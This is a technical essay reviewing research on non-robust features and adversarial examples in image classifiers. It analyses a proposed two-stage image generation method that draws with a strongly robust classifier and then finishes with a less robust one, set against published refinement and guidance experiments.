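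To look for entanglement between robust and non-robust features, they trained networks on adversarial examples with the attacker's labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust classifier's features. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the rebuilt images should contain nothing these networks could use. The range in the table covers images rebuilt from classifiers with training budgets between 1/16 and 1.

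| Dataset | Attacker's targets | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on rebuilt images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed permutation | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11% |
| ImageNet-9 | fixed permutation | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11% |

The networks trained with random targets do clearly better than chance, but leakage could explain that. The fixed permutation rules out this explanation, and with it the CIFAR-10 networks beat chance by only one to four percentage points. Springer and colleagues reply that the visible features should push these networks below chance, so any margin above it understates the entanglement. That argument is sound, although the margin is still small. The margin is larger on ImageNet-9, but the chance level of 11% assumes that the nine classes are weighted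 equally. In the grouping by Ilyas and colleagues, which Springer and colleagues adopted, dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If the test set kept those proportions, a network could beat 11% merely by predicting "dog" more often than the other classes.

Another, stronger finding of theirs is that a standard ResNet-50 was 58.3% accurate on images rebuilt from another standard network's features, but 79.9% accurate on images rebuilt from the features of a network trained with a budget of only 1/16. Networks seem to share slightly robust features more than they share the features of standard networks. Attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong label, with a budget of 2, rarely worked on other networks when produced with a standard classifier, but worked far more often when produced with a slightly robust one. So the most widely shared patterns may be those that are slightly more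 robust than the most fragile ones.

### Do other kinds of learning use them?

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features remain useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three label-free training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise.

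Li and colleagues used each method to train networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation, using the same dataset's labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided its accuracy by that of a network trained on the original images, and took the lowest ratio across all the methods, including ordinary supervised training. This ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. For a method that reaches 80% accuracy on the original images, guessing would give a ratio of about 0.125, so the non-robust features did poorly but better than chance.

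Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods. For example, one contrastive network was 78.51% accurate without an attack and 70.31% accurate under an attack on its contrastive loss. An attack on the classification loss of a network trained with labels reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, comparable to a meaningless mark added to every image of a class. Their experiments support the claim of specificity well. Non-robust features extracted from the other three kinds of network also worked best with the method that had produced them. For example, features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning and 18.71% with supervised learning.

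Whether this makes the features unreal depends on what "real" means. Each non-robust image shows one thing but has the label of another, and only a faint pattern links the image to its label. Training without labels does little to make a network keep that pattern. Contrastive training is designed to make a network ignore small alterations, and leaving the pattern out barely increases the error of a network that reconstructs pixels. The test therefore shows that these methods do not pick up such patterns, but it does not rule out their presence in ordinary photographs, where Ilyas and colleagues found them useful.

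Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers consider more reliable than PGD alone. A network trained on it with labels kept 18.93% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% in the original paper. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 it kept 12.37%, though that budget allows larger ℓ2 changes, up to 0.87. Without random flips and crops during training, the 18.93% (19.49% in a separate run) fell to 8.24%. Networks that learned from the robust images without labels had almost no resistance to attack. Removing fragile features from the data evidently makes a network slightly more robust, but it does not replace adversarial training.

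### Features packed too tightly

The explanations so far attribute the fragility to patterns in the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes much of it to the way a network stores its features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works on ordinary images because only a few features are active at a time, so the overlaps cause little interference.

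An attacker can make many small interferences add up. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each of the other 99 overlaps with a target feature by 0.2. If the attacker changes each of the 99 by 0.01 in the right direction, the target appears to change by about 0.2, although the whole change has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.1. The change would look like noise in a picture because it mixes tiny amounts of 99 unrelated features.

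Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Across a series of 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so their arrangement also matters. Adversarial training reduced superposition for the same data. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one.

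In the toy networks, each property influences the other. Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows all their features. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and measured how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that describes activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a given number of entries, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which suggests that these networks contain less superposition.

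Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation for this, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues seems to provide one. If adversarial training makes a network discard features because they are fragile in the data, fewer features remain in the same number of dimensions. This reduces superposition and leaves the autoencoder less to describe. Testing which account is right would require changing superposition directly in a real network, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method for this exists.

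They explain the experiment with mislabelled adversarial examples by arguing that the changes contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. For this explanation to work across network designs, different networks would have to pack their features in similar ways.

### Medical images

Looking for non-robust features in other kinds of image helps test whether they are peculiar to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for them in five medical datasets, including tissue slides, CT scans and ultrasound. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

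Networks trained only on adversarial examples with randomly chosen targets did well above chance on all five datasets. Their accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, where guessing would get 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it was 81.62%, close to the 83.68% of an adversarially trained network. Random targets allow leakage, so these figures may overstate the contribution of non-robust features.

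Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images that they had not trained on, with added noise, blur, altered contrast and similar faults:

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

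On four of the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images and raised it on corrupted ones. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where it did not raise accuracy on corrupted images. Non-robust features thus help as long as new images come from the same source and are not degraded. However, the corruptions were artificial, and the networks were not trained on them. Mouton and colleagues note that such training might narrow the gap, and that they did not test images from other hospitals or devices.

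### What a person would see

The experiments give good evidence that faint patterns can predict labels, but much weaker evidence that people could recognise them. The theory in the original paper shows how a pattern can predict labels without being recognisable. Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes whose images form Gaussian clouds around μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, which divides the difference between the classes in each direction by the variance of the images in that direction.

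Suppose an image is two numbers, with μ = (1, 0.03) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. A person comparing typical images would notice only the first number. But the second differs by six standard deviations between the classes and the first by only two, and the gradient is (1, 300). Following it changes almost nothing except the faint number. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, adversarial training in effect replaces Σ with

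Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ tends to fall as the training budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the gradient becomes about (0.84, 0.29), which is much closer to the difference that a person would notice. In this model the faint number is a genuine difference between the classes. The standard classifier's gradient still gives a misleading picture of the class, because it exaggerates that difference enormously.

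In one of the *Distill* comments, Reiichiro Nakano found that a robust ResNet is better than a standard one at style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how much a small change to an image could alter each layer's output. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet, which both work for style transfer, were almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet. When the team used a single layer to represent the style, the transfer worked only if that layer was stable.

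People may be able to see some of what a classifier responds to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. But picking a label from a short list is much easier than recognising an object, and a vague resemblance is enough to beat chance. The essay suggests that people may lack the visual acuity for non-robust features, or be unable to see fine patterns spread over a whole image.

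Non-robust features are easy to produce. A few PGD steps on a standard classifier will add them to any picture, and subtracting the original leaves a pattern that looks like static and stays unrecognisable even when amplified enough to see. If Springer and colleagues are right, some of these patterns belong to fur, whiskers or other real detail, and a finishing pass might bring that detail out. But a pattern's usefulness to a classifier is no evidence that it belongs to real detail, since networks have learned to classify photographs from changes that nobody could see.

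## How would generation in two stages work?

In two-stage generation, a strongly robust classifier would generate the image, and a less robust or standard classifier would then retouch it. Real photographs contain faint patterns that a robust classifier has learned not to use, so following its gradient is unlikely to add them. A second classifier that still uses these patterns might add them.

This can improve a picture only if the faint patterns are part of what photographs of the class look like. In a Reddit discussion of the 2019 paper on non-robust features, a reader asked whether the patterns might be a quirk of one test set. There is some evidence that they are more than that. Andrew Ilyas tried the networks from his experiments on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs, and reported that they still did non-trivially well. But a pattern can be typical of the photographs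 without belonging to the object. Another participant suggested that people photograph insects in macro mode, which might leave a faint trace in the image. A finishing pass could then add that trace instead of refining the insect's legs.

No paper appears to have tested exactly this two-stage procedure, and it is unclear who first proposed it. It does not come up in the 115-comment Reddit thread or in two later forum posts on related subjects, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* and *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*. Predictions about it therefore rest on arithmetic and on reasoning from other experiments.

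### The procedure

Call the strongly robust classifier A and the less robust one B. Starting from a seed x₀ and a target class y, the two stages look for

x₁ = argmin L_A(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε₁

x₂ = argmin L_B(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₁‖₂ ≤ ε₂

where L_A and L_B are the losses of the two classifiers and the synthesis budget ε₂ is much smaller than ε₁. PGD does the searching in both stages. The first is the single-stage method of Santurkar and colleagues, unchanged.

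The second budget limits how far B can move from the first picture, x₁, rather than from the seed. If B could move anywhere within a large distance of the seed, it could undo A's changes and use the whole budget for its own patterns.

For B, x₁ is an elaborate seed, like the sketches and photographs that Santurkar and colleagues also used as starting images. Their super-resolution method resembles a finishing pass, but it uses a robust classifier, so it strengthens features that such a classifier already recognises. Two-stage generation would change the classifier as well as the budget.

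### What budgets of 40 and 3 can buy

Suppose the pictures are 224 by 224 pixels and classifier A has a training budget of 3. The first stage uses the ImageNet settings of Santurkar and colleagues. The step settings for the second stage are only an illustration.

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Gaussian seed | result of stage one |
| Synthesis budget | 40 | 3 |
| Steps | 60 of size 1 | 20 of size 0.25 |
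| Largest RMS change, in 8-bit brightness levels | 26 | 2 |

The finished picture is at most 40 + 3 = 43 from the seed. If the second change is at right angles to the first, the distance is √(40² + 3²), or about 40.1, so the finishing pass adds very little to it.

A budget of 3 is too small to add visible detail everywhere. Changing n pixel values by a each uses a·√n of the budget. A whisker 30 pixels long and one pixel wide covers 90 values, three per pixel, so brightening it by 0.2 uses 0.2 × √90, or about 1.9. Two such whiskers use 2.7 and three would require 3.3, so the second stage can add only two. A fur texture of ±0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) over a third of the picture would require 11.2. To fit the budget, the texture would have to be reduced to about 3 levels, which is hard to see.

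A larger second budget would give B room to add fur, but also to change more of A's picture. At a budget of 11, a change spread evenly over the image would shift each value by about 7 brightness levels, enough for visible grain if B adds noise. How much this matters depends on what B's gradient contains.

### If the second classifier is standard

A standard classifier can assign almost all its probability to the target class after an invisible change to the image. Suppose B splits its probability equally between "Norwich terrier", the target, and "Airedale", and the target score's lead grows by 20 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. After a change of 0.5, which averages a third of a brightness level, the lead is 10 and the probability of "Norwich terrier" is 99.995%. The loss is then close to zero, although the picture looks the same.

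Because PGD scales each gradient to length 1, it would keep changing the image until it reached the budget of 3, and would probably leave faint static. A designer could stop early, but couldn't tell from the loss when the picture looked best.

In many cases B may have little to correct even at the start. The Inception network that computes the IS is itself a standard classifier, and the robust classifier's ImageNet pictures scored 259.0 with it. If Inception's predictions are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, its uncertainty about each picture was on average equivalent to an even choice among about 1,000/259 = 3.9 classes. For real training images, which scored 331.9, the figure is 3.0. A standard network can evidently classify such pictures almost as easily as photographs, whether or not they contain the faint patterns that photographs have, so the usual loss is a poor measure of what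 is missing.

The static that B adds might still contain small pieces of real detail if non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, as Springer and colleagues argue, though perhaps too faint and mixed together to see. Robust features could also leak into the static. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy of a network trained on randomly targeted adversarial examples to such leakage. So a standard finishing pass would probably add a little of what A already draws, along with the patterns that A ignores.

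But some of the static may be worthless, like the adversarial examples that *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) traces to faults of a single classifier. The network's design can also add patterns. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* suggests that high-frequency patterns in feature visualisations come from layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring values, and compares them with the checkerboard patterns that GANs sometimes produce. Such patterns would make a picture look less like a photograph.

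The choice of standard classifier may also matter. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that very large vision transformers still have adversarial examples, but less strange-looking ones, because the networks rely more on shape. The discussion cites ViT-22B, which followed shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Such a network might add more visible detail than a standard ResNet-50, but its reliance on shape could also make it a poor source of fine texture.

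### If the second classifier is weakly robust

A weakly robust classifier has a small training budget, such as 0.5. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* uses the term "slightly robust" for classifiers that resist adversarial examples of small magnitude. A weakly robust classifier should ignore the faintest patterns but still use some that A has learned to ignore.

In a simplified model of how this could affect the image, each class differs from the others by several orthogonal patterns, each with its own ℓ2 norm. An attacker can erase any pattern whose norm is no larger than the attack budget. Classifier A, trained with a budget of 3, therefore learns only patterns with norms above 3. A classifier trained with a budget of 0.5 can also use patterns with norms between 0.5 and 3, which a second stage is meant to supply.

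Adding k patterns of norm m produces a change of norm m·√k. A synthesis budget of 3 can therefore hold 2 patterns of norm 2, 36 of norm 0.5, or 3,600 of norm 0.05. A standard classifier can use the faintest patterns, and its gradient can greatly exaggerate them, as the earlier Gaussian example showed. Its finishing pass might then mix thousands of them, and the sum would look like static even if every pattern came from real dogs. With a weakly robust classifier, the same budget would have to go to far fewer and stronger patterns, so people would be more likely to recognise one.

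With a weakly robust classifier, edges and texture would be visible only if the pattern covers a small area. A pattern of ℓ2 norm 1 changes each value by about 7 brightness levels if it fills a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, but by less than one level if it covers the whole picture. An ℓ2 budget allows both, so it does not guarantee visible edges and texture.

PGD does sometimes concentrate its changes, for example on handwritten digits. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attack on the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. At an ℓ2 distance of around 4, the attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. However, the digits are only 28 by 28 pixels, so a distance of 4, which is enough to turn 16 white pixels black, can alter a digit much more than a photograph.

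For photographs, the essay cites an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained robust classifiers with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Changes of norm up to 30 that altered these classifiers' decisions also altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random noise of norm 30 had no effect on people. So the direction of a change can matter far more than its size, which supports choosing B carefully. But the largest changes were ten times the finishing budget in the example, and people were naming what the images showed rather than judging how realistic they looked.

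### More than two stages

The gap between a strongly robust classifier and a standard one is wide, and intermediate classifiers could fill it. With classifiers numbered from the most robust to the least, stage k looks for

x_k = argmin L_k(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x_(k−1)‖₂ ≤ ε_k

One cautious rule is to keep the synthesis budgets of all later stages together within the training budget of each earlier classifier. Every later change is then of a size that the earlier classifiers learned to ignore. Four stages could look like this:

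| Stage | Training budget | Synthesis budget | Budgets of all later stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 (standard) | 0.25 | none |

This protects the early work, though not perfectly, because robust classifiers still make mistakes within their training budget and were trained on photographs, not generated pictures. It also leaves very little room for change in the later stages. The second could add one whisker, and the fourth could change each value by an average of only 0.16 brightness levels. To add texture across the whole picture, a designer would have to break the rule and check after each stage that the first classifier still recognises what it was used to draw.

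Each intermediate classifier also needs its own adversarial training, which costs far more than the extra steps on any one picture.

### Why the strongly robust classifier goes first

The order of the stages matters because a deep network's gradient depends on the current picture. B can add fur along the edge of a dog's ear only if the picture already has an ear. A blurry seed has no ear, and if B ran first, A might later put the dog somewhere else. If both classifiers were linear, the order would hardly matter, because each pass would add nearly the same patterns to any starting image.

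The sizes of the changes also favour this order. A is trained to keep its prediction after a change of 3, so it will usually still recognise the dog after B has finished. B is not trained to keep its prediction after a change of 40. If B went first and added a faint pattern, A's change would typically shift the picture by about 40/388, or 0.1, along that pattern, even if the change were unrelated to it. This is twice the strength of a pattern of norm 0.05, so A could easily cancel such a pattern. A pattern of norm 1 would mostly survive, but it might no longer fit the picture around it.

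Using both classifiers at once, by minimising the sum of their losses, would avoid having to choose an order. But B's much steeper gradient would dominate until B became confident, then almost disappear, leaving A's gradient to determine nearly all further changes. The result might be an image shaped mostly by A, with just enough invisible change to keep B's loss low.

### Coarse and fine, robust and non-robust

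So far the proposal has treated two distinctions as one. Coarse and fine describe how a pattern varies across the picture, while robust and non-robust describe whether it still predicts the label after an attack. One participant in the thread with andrew_ilyas suspected that imperceptible features are "really small and high-frequency", and *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* likewise suggests thinking of non-robust features as very small ones. That post also points out that networks restricted to small patches of an image can still classify accurately. This shows that small features are useful, but not how large a change it takes to erase them.

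The definition of robust usefulness, which Goh restates, limits only the norm of the attacker's change. The ℓ2 norm stays the same if someone shuffles the positions of all the pixels in a pattern. A smooth gradient and the static made by shuffling it therefore cost the same to erase. All four combinations are possible on a 224 by 224 picture:

| Pattern | Scale | ℓ2 norm | Can a budget of 3 erase it? |
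|---|---|---|---|
| Tint of 1/255 over the whole picture | coarse | 1.5 | yes |
| Tint of 0.1 over the whole picture | coarse | 39 | no |
| Stripes of ±0.02 on a 50 by 50 patch | fine | 1.7 | yes |
| Stripes of ±0.5 on a 50 by 50 patch | fine | 43 | no |

An attacker can completely remove a faint uniform tint, the coarsest possible pattern, but can barely weaken strong stripes, even though they are fine-grained. Generating with a strongly robust classifier in the first stage can therefore produce a zebra's stripes, while some of the changes made with a standard classifier in the second stage can go into an invisible tint.

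In practice the two distinctions tend to coincide, because a faint pattern is useful only if photographs otherwise vary little along it. Suppose the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1. A tint of 1/255 is one twenty-fifth of that, so it is almost no evidence of the class. A fine pattern with the same norm as the tint, 1.5, would stand out by three standard deviations if photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.5 along it. Photographs generally vary less in fine patterns than in broad ones, so useful non-robust features will often be fine patterns. Goh's search among linear features is consistent with this, since the fine-grained patterns he examined were less robust than the broad ones.

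Whether a feature is robust also depends on what the attacker can do. andrew_ilyas gave the example of an attacker who may replace the background of a photograph, which makes "sky" a non-robust feature even though it is large, plainly visible and useful for telling planes from dogs. Under an ℓ2 attack, the faint tint in the table is robust at a budget of 1 but not at 3. Each classifier in a series of stages therefore has a different threshold for robustness, but the threshold is always on a pattern's norm, not its scale. A designer who wants broad shapes first and fine detail later has to control scale directly, for example by optimising a small version of the picture before a large one.

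## Does a finishing stage with a less robust classifier improve the picture?

The closest published experiments each differ from the two-stage procedure in some way. Some refine finished pictures from another kind of generator, one uses a single weakly robust classifier throughout, and others guide a diffusion model while the picture is still forming. They suggest that finishing with a standard classifier works poorly, at least for pictures that are already good. They don't show whether finishing with a weakly robust classifier would work better than taking more steps with the strongly robust one.

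### Refining finished pictures

Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, improve pictures from existing generators by running PGD on a robust classifier. The method works as follows.

1. Take a generated picture and its intended class. If the generator had no intended class, let the classifier choose the likeliest one, after shifting its class scores so that it does not choose some classes far too often.
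2. Run seven PGD steps that lower the loss for this class, staying within an ℓ2 synthesis budget ε of the picture. Each step has size 1.5·ε/7.

Ganz and Elad's method works like the second stage of two-stage generation, except that the first picture comes from a separate generator and the finisher is normally a strongly robust classifier. They adjusted the budget to the generator. For 128 by 128 pictures from a good diffusion model they used 1.5, which allows an RMS change of about 2 brightness levels. A finishing budget of 3 at 224 by 224 pixels allows about the same change per value.

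They then compared several finishers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures from this diffusion model:

| Finishing classifier | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.19 |
| The diffusion model's own guiding classifier | 2.77 |
| Robust ResNet-50, training budget 3 | 2.53 |

The guiding classifier was trained on noisy images and had already helped make these pictures. Kaur et al. and Zhu et al. found that training on noise gives a classifier some perceptual alignment, so the guiding classifier's robustness is probably between that of the other two.

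A finishing pass of about the proposed size with a standard classifier made the pictures worse, which is evidence against using one for this stage. If anything, FID should have favoured the standard classifier, because adversarial changes often transfer to Inception, the network FID uses.

But the differences are small, and the ImageNet results have no error ranges. For what appears to be the same refinement with the robust classifier, an appendix to the paper gives an FID of 2.75 instead of 2.53. That difference of 0.22 is as large as the amount by which the standard classifier worsened the FID, and an FID of 2.75 would put the robust classifier almost level with the guiding one. Ganz and Elad also don't report searching separately for the standard classifier's best budget, and a smaller one might have done less harm.

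The starting pictures limit the comparison more seriously, because they came from a diffusion model. Such a model learns fine detail as well as coarse shapes from photographs, so a standard classifier may have had little to add. The robust classifier had played no part in making the pictures and could contribute something new. In two-stage generation, the robust classifier has already guided the picture for 60 steps. The finishers could rank differently there, because the picture may lack the faint patterns that the robust classifier ignores.

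Another experiment in the paper starts from poorer pictures, which an older GAN called WGAN-GP had generated for CIFAR-10. Only the finisher's training budget varied:

| Training budget of the finisher | FID |
|---|---|
| No finishing | 22.32 |
| 0 (standard) | 19.71 |
| 0.25 | 18.79 |
| 0.5 | 16.28 |
| 1 | 15.87 |

Here the standard classifier improved the FID about 40% as much as the most robust one did. A standard finisher therefore does not always raise the FID, and pictures from a robust classifier alone also leave plenty of room for improvement. However, the FID kept falling as robustness rose, with no sign that a weakly robust finisher is best. The GAN's pictures probably had coarse faults that a robust classifier could repair, whereas a strongly robust first stage would already have fixed many of these. The synthesis budget was also much larger, allowing an RMS change of about 11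 brightness levels.

Ganz and Elad also showed people 100 pairs of diffusion-generated pictures, before and after refinement with the robust classifier. In 1,038 answers, people preferred the refined picture 56% of the time and the original 19% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The survey did not include pictures finished with a standard classifier.

Two of their observations weaken the reason for changing classifiers. The robust classifier mainly altered edges and textures, which sharpened the pictures and raised their contrast, so it can add fine detail within a small budget. When they displayed the intermediate steps for some very poor pictures, the coarse shape changed first and the fine details later, so PGD on one robust classifier may already work from coarse to fine without a second stage.

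### A finisher that learns from generated pictures

A standard classifier isn't trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs. In *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarially-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination*, Golan, Ganz and Elad (2024) trained a finisher, which they call a joint model, both to classify pictures and to make this distinction. Its score for a class should be high for a real photograph of that class and low for a generated one.

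They refined 64 by 64 pictures from consistency models, which learn to turn noise into an image in one or two steps rather than a diffusion model's many. Some of these models learn from an existing diffusion model ("distillation") and others learn directly ("training"). Each cell below gives the value before refinement, then after refinement with a non-robust joint model (one without adversarial training), and then with a robust one of the same network design. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall among real ones in a network's feature space.

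| Generator | FID | IS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 step | 13.00 / 12.30 / 8.83 | 28.83 / 35.62 / 55.67 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.73 |
| Training, 2 steps | 11.12 / 11.28 / 7.98 | 27.28 / 33.16 / 46.33 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Distillation, 1 step | 6.20 / 6.33 / 4.84 | 39.87 / 45.55 / 58.73 | 0.67 / 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Distillation, 2 steps | 4.69 / 4.66 / 3.78 | 42.28 / 46.37 / 55.13 | 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.71 |

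The robust model improved all three measures every time. The non-robust model raised the IS every time, but it lowered precision in three cases and clearly improved the FID only for the worst generator. We would expect this if the non-robust model's changes made pictures easier for Inception to classify without making them more realistic.

These results strengthen the case against a non-robust finisher, since even training it to tell generated pictures from photographs did not make its gradients reliable. They don't cover weakly robust finishers, and the pictures again came from a separate generator. But they suggest that a designer could change the two-stage proposal by training the second classifier, partly on adversarial examples, to tell the first one's pictures from photographs. It would then learn directly what the first stage leaves out.

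### One weakly robust classifier

The best evidence for weak robustness comes from image editing. Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *MAGIC*, start with one photograph, a mask that marks an object in it, and a second mask that gives the object a new position or shape. Their program begins from random noise and minimises

L(x′, c) + η·D(x′, x) + γ·M(x′, y′) + κ·P(x′) + ν·S(x′, x)

Here x is the photograph, x′ the new picture, c the class that the classifier assigns to the photograph, and y′ the new mask. L is the classification loss. The other terms are regularisers, and the Greek letters are their weights:

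- D comes from a discriminator that compares small patches of the two pictures, each 21 by 21 pixels.
- M uses a small network that has learned to find the object in the photograph, and penalises any mismatch with the new mask.
- P penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.
- S compares the averages and spreads of the classifier's internal activations for the two pictures.

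The classifier is a ResNet-50 with a training budget of only 0.05, which allows an RMS change of about a thirtieth of a brightness level. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues call it "quasi-robust" because it hardly resists real attacks but keeps the accuracy of a standard classifier. The method needs that accuracy because mislabelling the photograph would steer the new picture towards the wrong class.

They chose weak robustness after running an earlier editing method, IMAGINE, with a series of classifiers. The standard classifier produced objects in fragments. A slightly robust classifier held the parts together better, and a little more robustness gave unbroken objects. Strongly robust classifiers produced blurry objects with missing details. The gradients on photographs changed in a similar way. Edges appeared in the gradients as soon as the training budget rose above zero, but at a budget of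 5 the gradients followed mainly the coarse edges.

Two-stage generation needs this behaviour from its second classifier, but the only evidence that strong robustness loses detail is example pictures. The paper's FID comparison includes no strongly robust classifier. Replacing IMAGINE's standard classifier with the quasi-robust one improved the FID for objects from 75.90 to 60.99, but worsened it slightly for scenes, from 79.14 to 82.11. The complete method reached 30.79 and 41.36, so the other components contributed most of the improvement. A survey of 120 people did not compare levels of robustness, but respondents preferred MAGIC to another editing method, DeepSIM, in 55% of comparisons for objects and 87% for scenes.

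MAGIC also doesn't test staging, because it uses the same classifier from the initial noise to the finished picture. Its regularisers provide much of what a strongly robust first stage would otherwise provide. The mask determines the layout, and the patch discriminator carries over texture from the photograph. MAGIC switches on the discriminator only after 5,000 steps, so it settles some of the layout before it copies texture, but Rouhsedaghat and colleagues added this delay to make the process more stable and to fit the mask better.

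A weakly robust classifier may thus be a good source of detail once something else has fixed the layout. A picture from a strongly robust classifier might fix the layout as well as a mask does, but there would be no real photograph to supply texture. The starting point may explain the difference from Ganz and Elad's results, in which a strongly robust classifier sharpened edges. Their pictures already contained edges that the classifier could strengthen, whereas IMAGINE had to draw the object from noise.

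### Guidance while the picture forms

A diffusion model offers another way to settle coarse content before fine. At step t, the partly denoised picture is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where x₀ is a clean image, the noise has standard deviation 1, and α_t rises from 0 to 1 as the picture forms. In classifier guidance, each step also moves the picture along s·∇ log p(y | x_t, t), the gradient of the target class's log-probability times a strength s. The classifier receives t as an input, so it knows how noisy the picture is.

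At α_t = 0.2, the noise has twice the weight of the image. A pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1 then stands out by only half a standard deviation, while one with a norm of 40 stands out by 20. At α_t = 0.99, the smaller pattern stands out by about 10. A good classifier can therefore respond only to large patterns early on and to smaller ones later. It behaves somewhat like the long series of classifiers in the multi-stage version of the proposal, except that the noise, rather than the training budget, sets the threshold.

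Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) added adversarial training to such a classifier in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They mixed noise into each training photograph and then attacked the result with up to seven PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because full attacks on very noisy images would have been too hard for the classifier early in training. These are the results on 128 by 128 ImageNet pictures, with the best guidance strength for each classifier. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

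| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Ordinary guidance already halves the FID, and robustness adds only a little. In a survey with 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust version and 32.4% the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the best FIDs with guidance were 7.58 and 7.62, close to the 7.67 without it. The training budget also made little difference there, with FIDs of 7.62, 7.60 and 7.63 for budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

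The gap is probably small because the ordinary guiding classifier also learns from noisy images, which Kawar and colleagues acknowledge makes its gradients easier to interpret. Their theoretical argument for robust guidance is less convincing because it concerns the gradients of the class scores, while guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability. They prove that adding the same function g(x) to every class score changes the scores' gradients but not the loss, so standard training leaves those gradients unconstrained. But g(x) cancels out of the log-probability, so it has no effect on guidance. The earlier two-pixel example supports their point better, since its two classifiers agree on every real image but give different gradients for guidance.

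The experiment is better evidence for robust gradients in general than for switching from strong to weak robustness. The training budget was the same at every noise level, and the diffusion model generated most of the image. A more direct test would use the robust classifier for the first 200 of the 250 steps and the ordinary one for the last 50, then repeat the test with the order reversed.

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) move further from the two-stage proposal in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, which uses flow models, models that carry noise to images along smooth paths. They run the paths backwards from real photographs and train a robust classifier to tell points on these paths from points on the paths of generated pictures. Between generation steps, the classifier's gradient nudges the picture towards the photographs' paths. They report better FIDs on CIFAR-10 and on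 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures.

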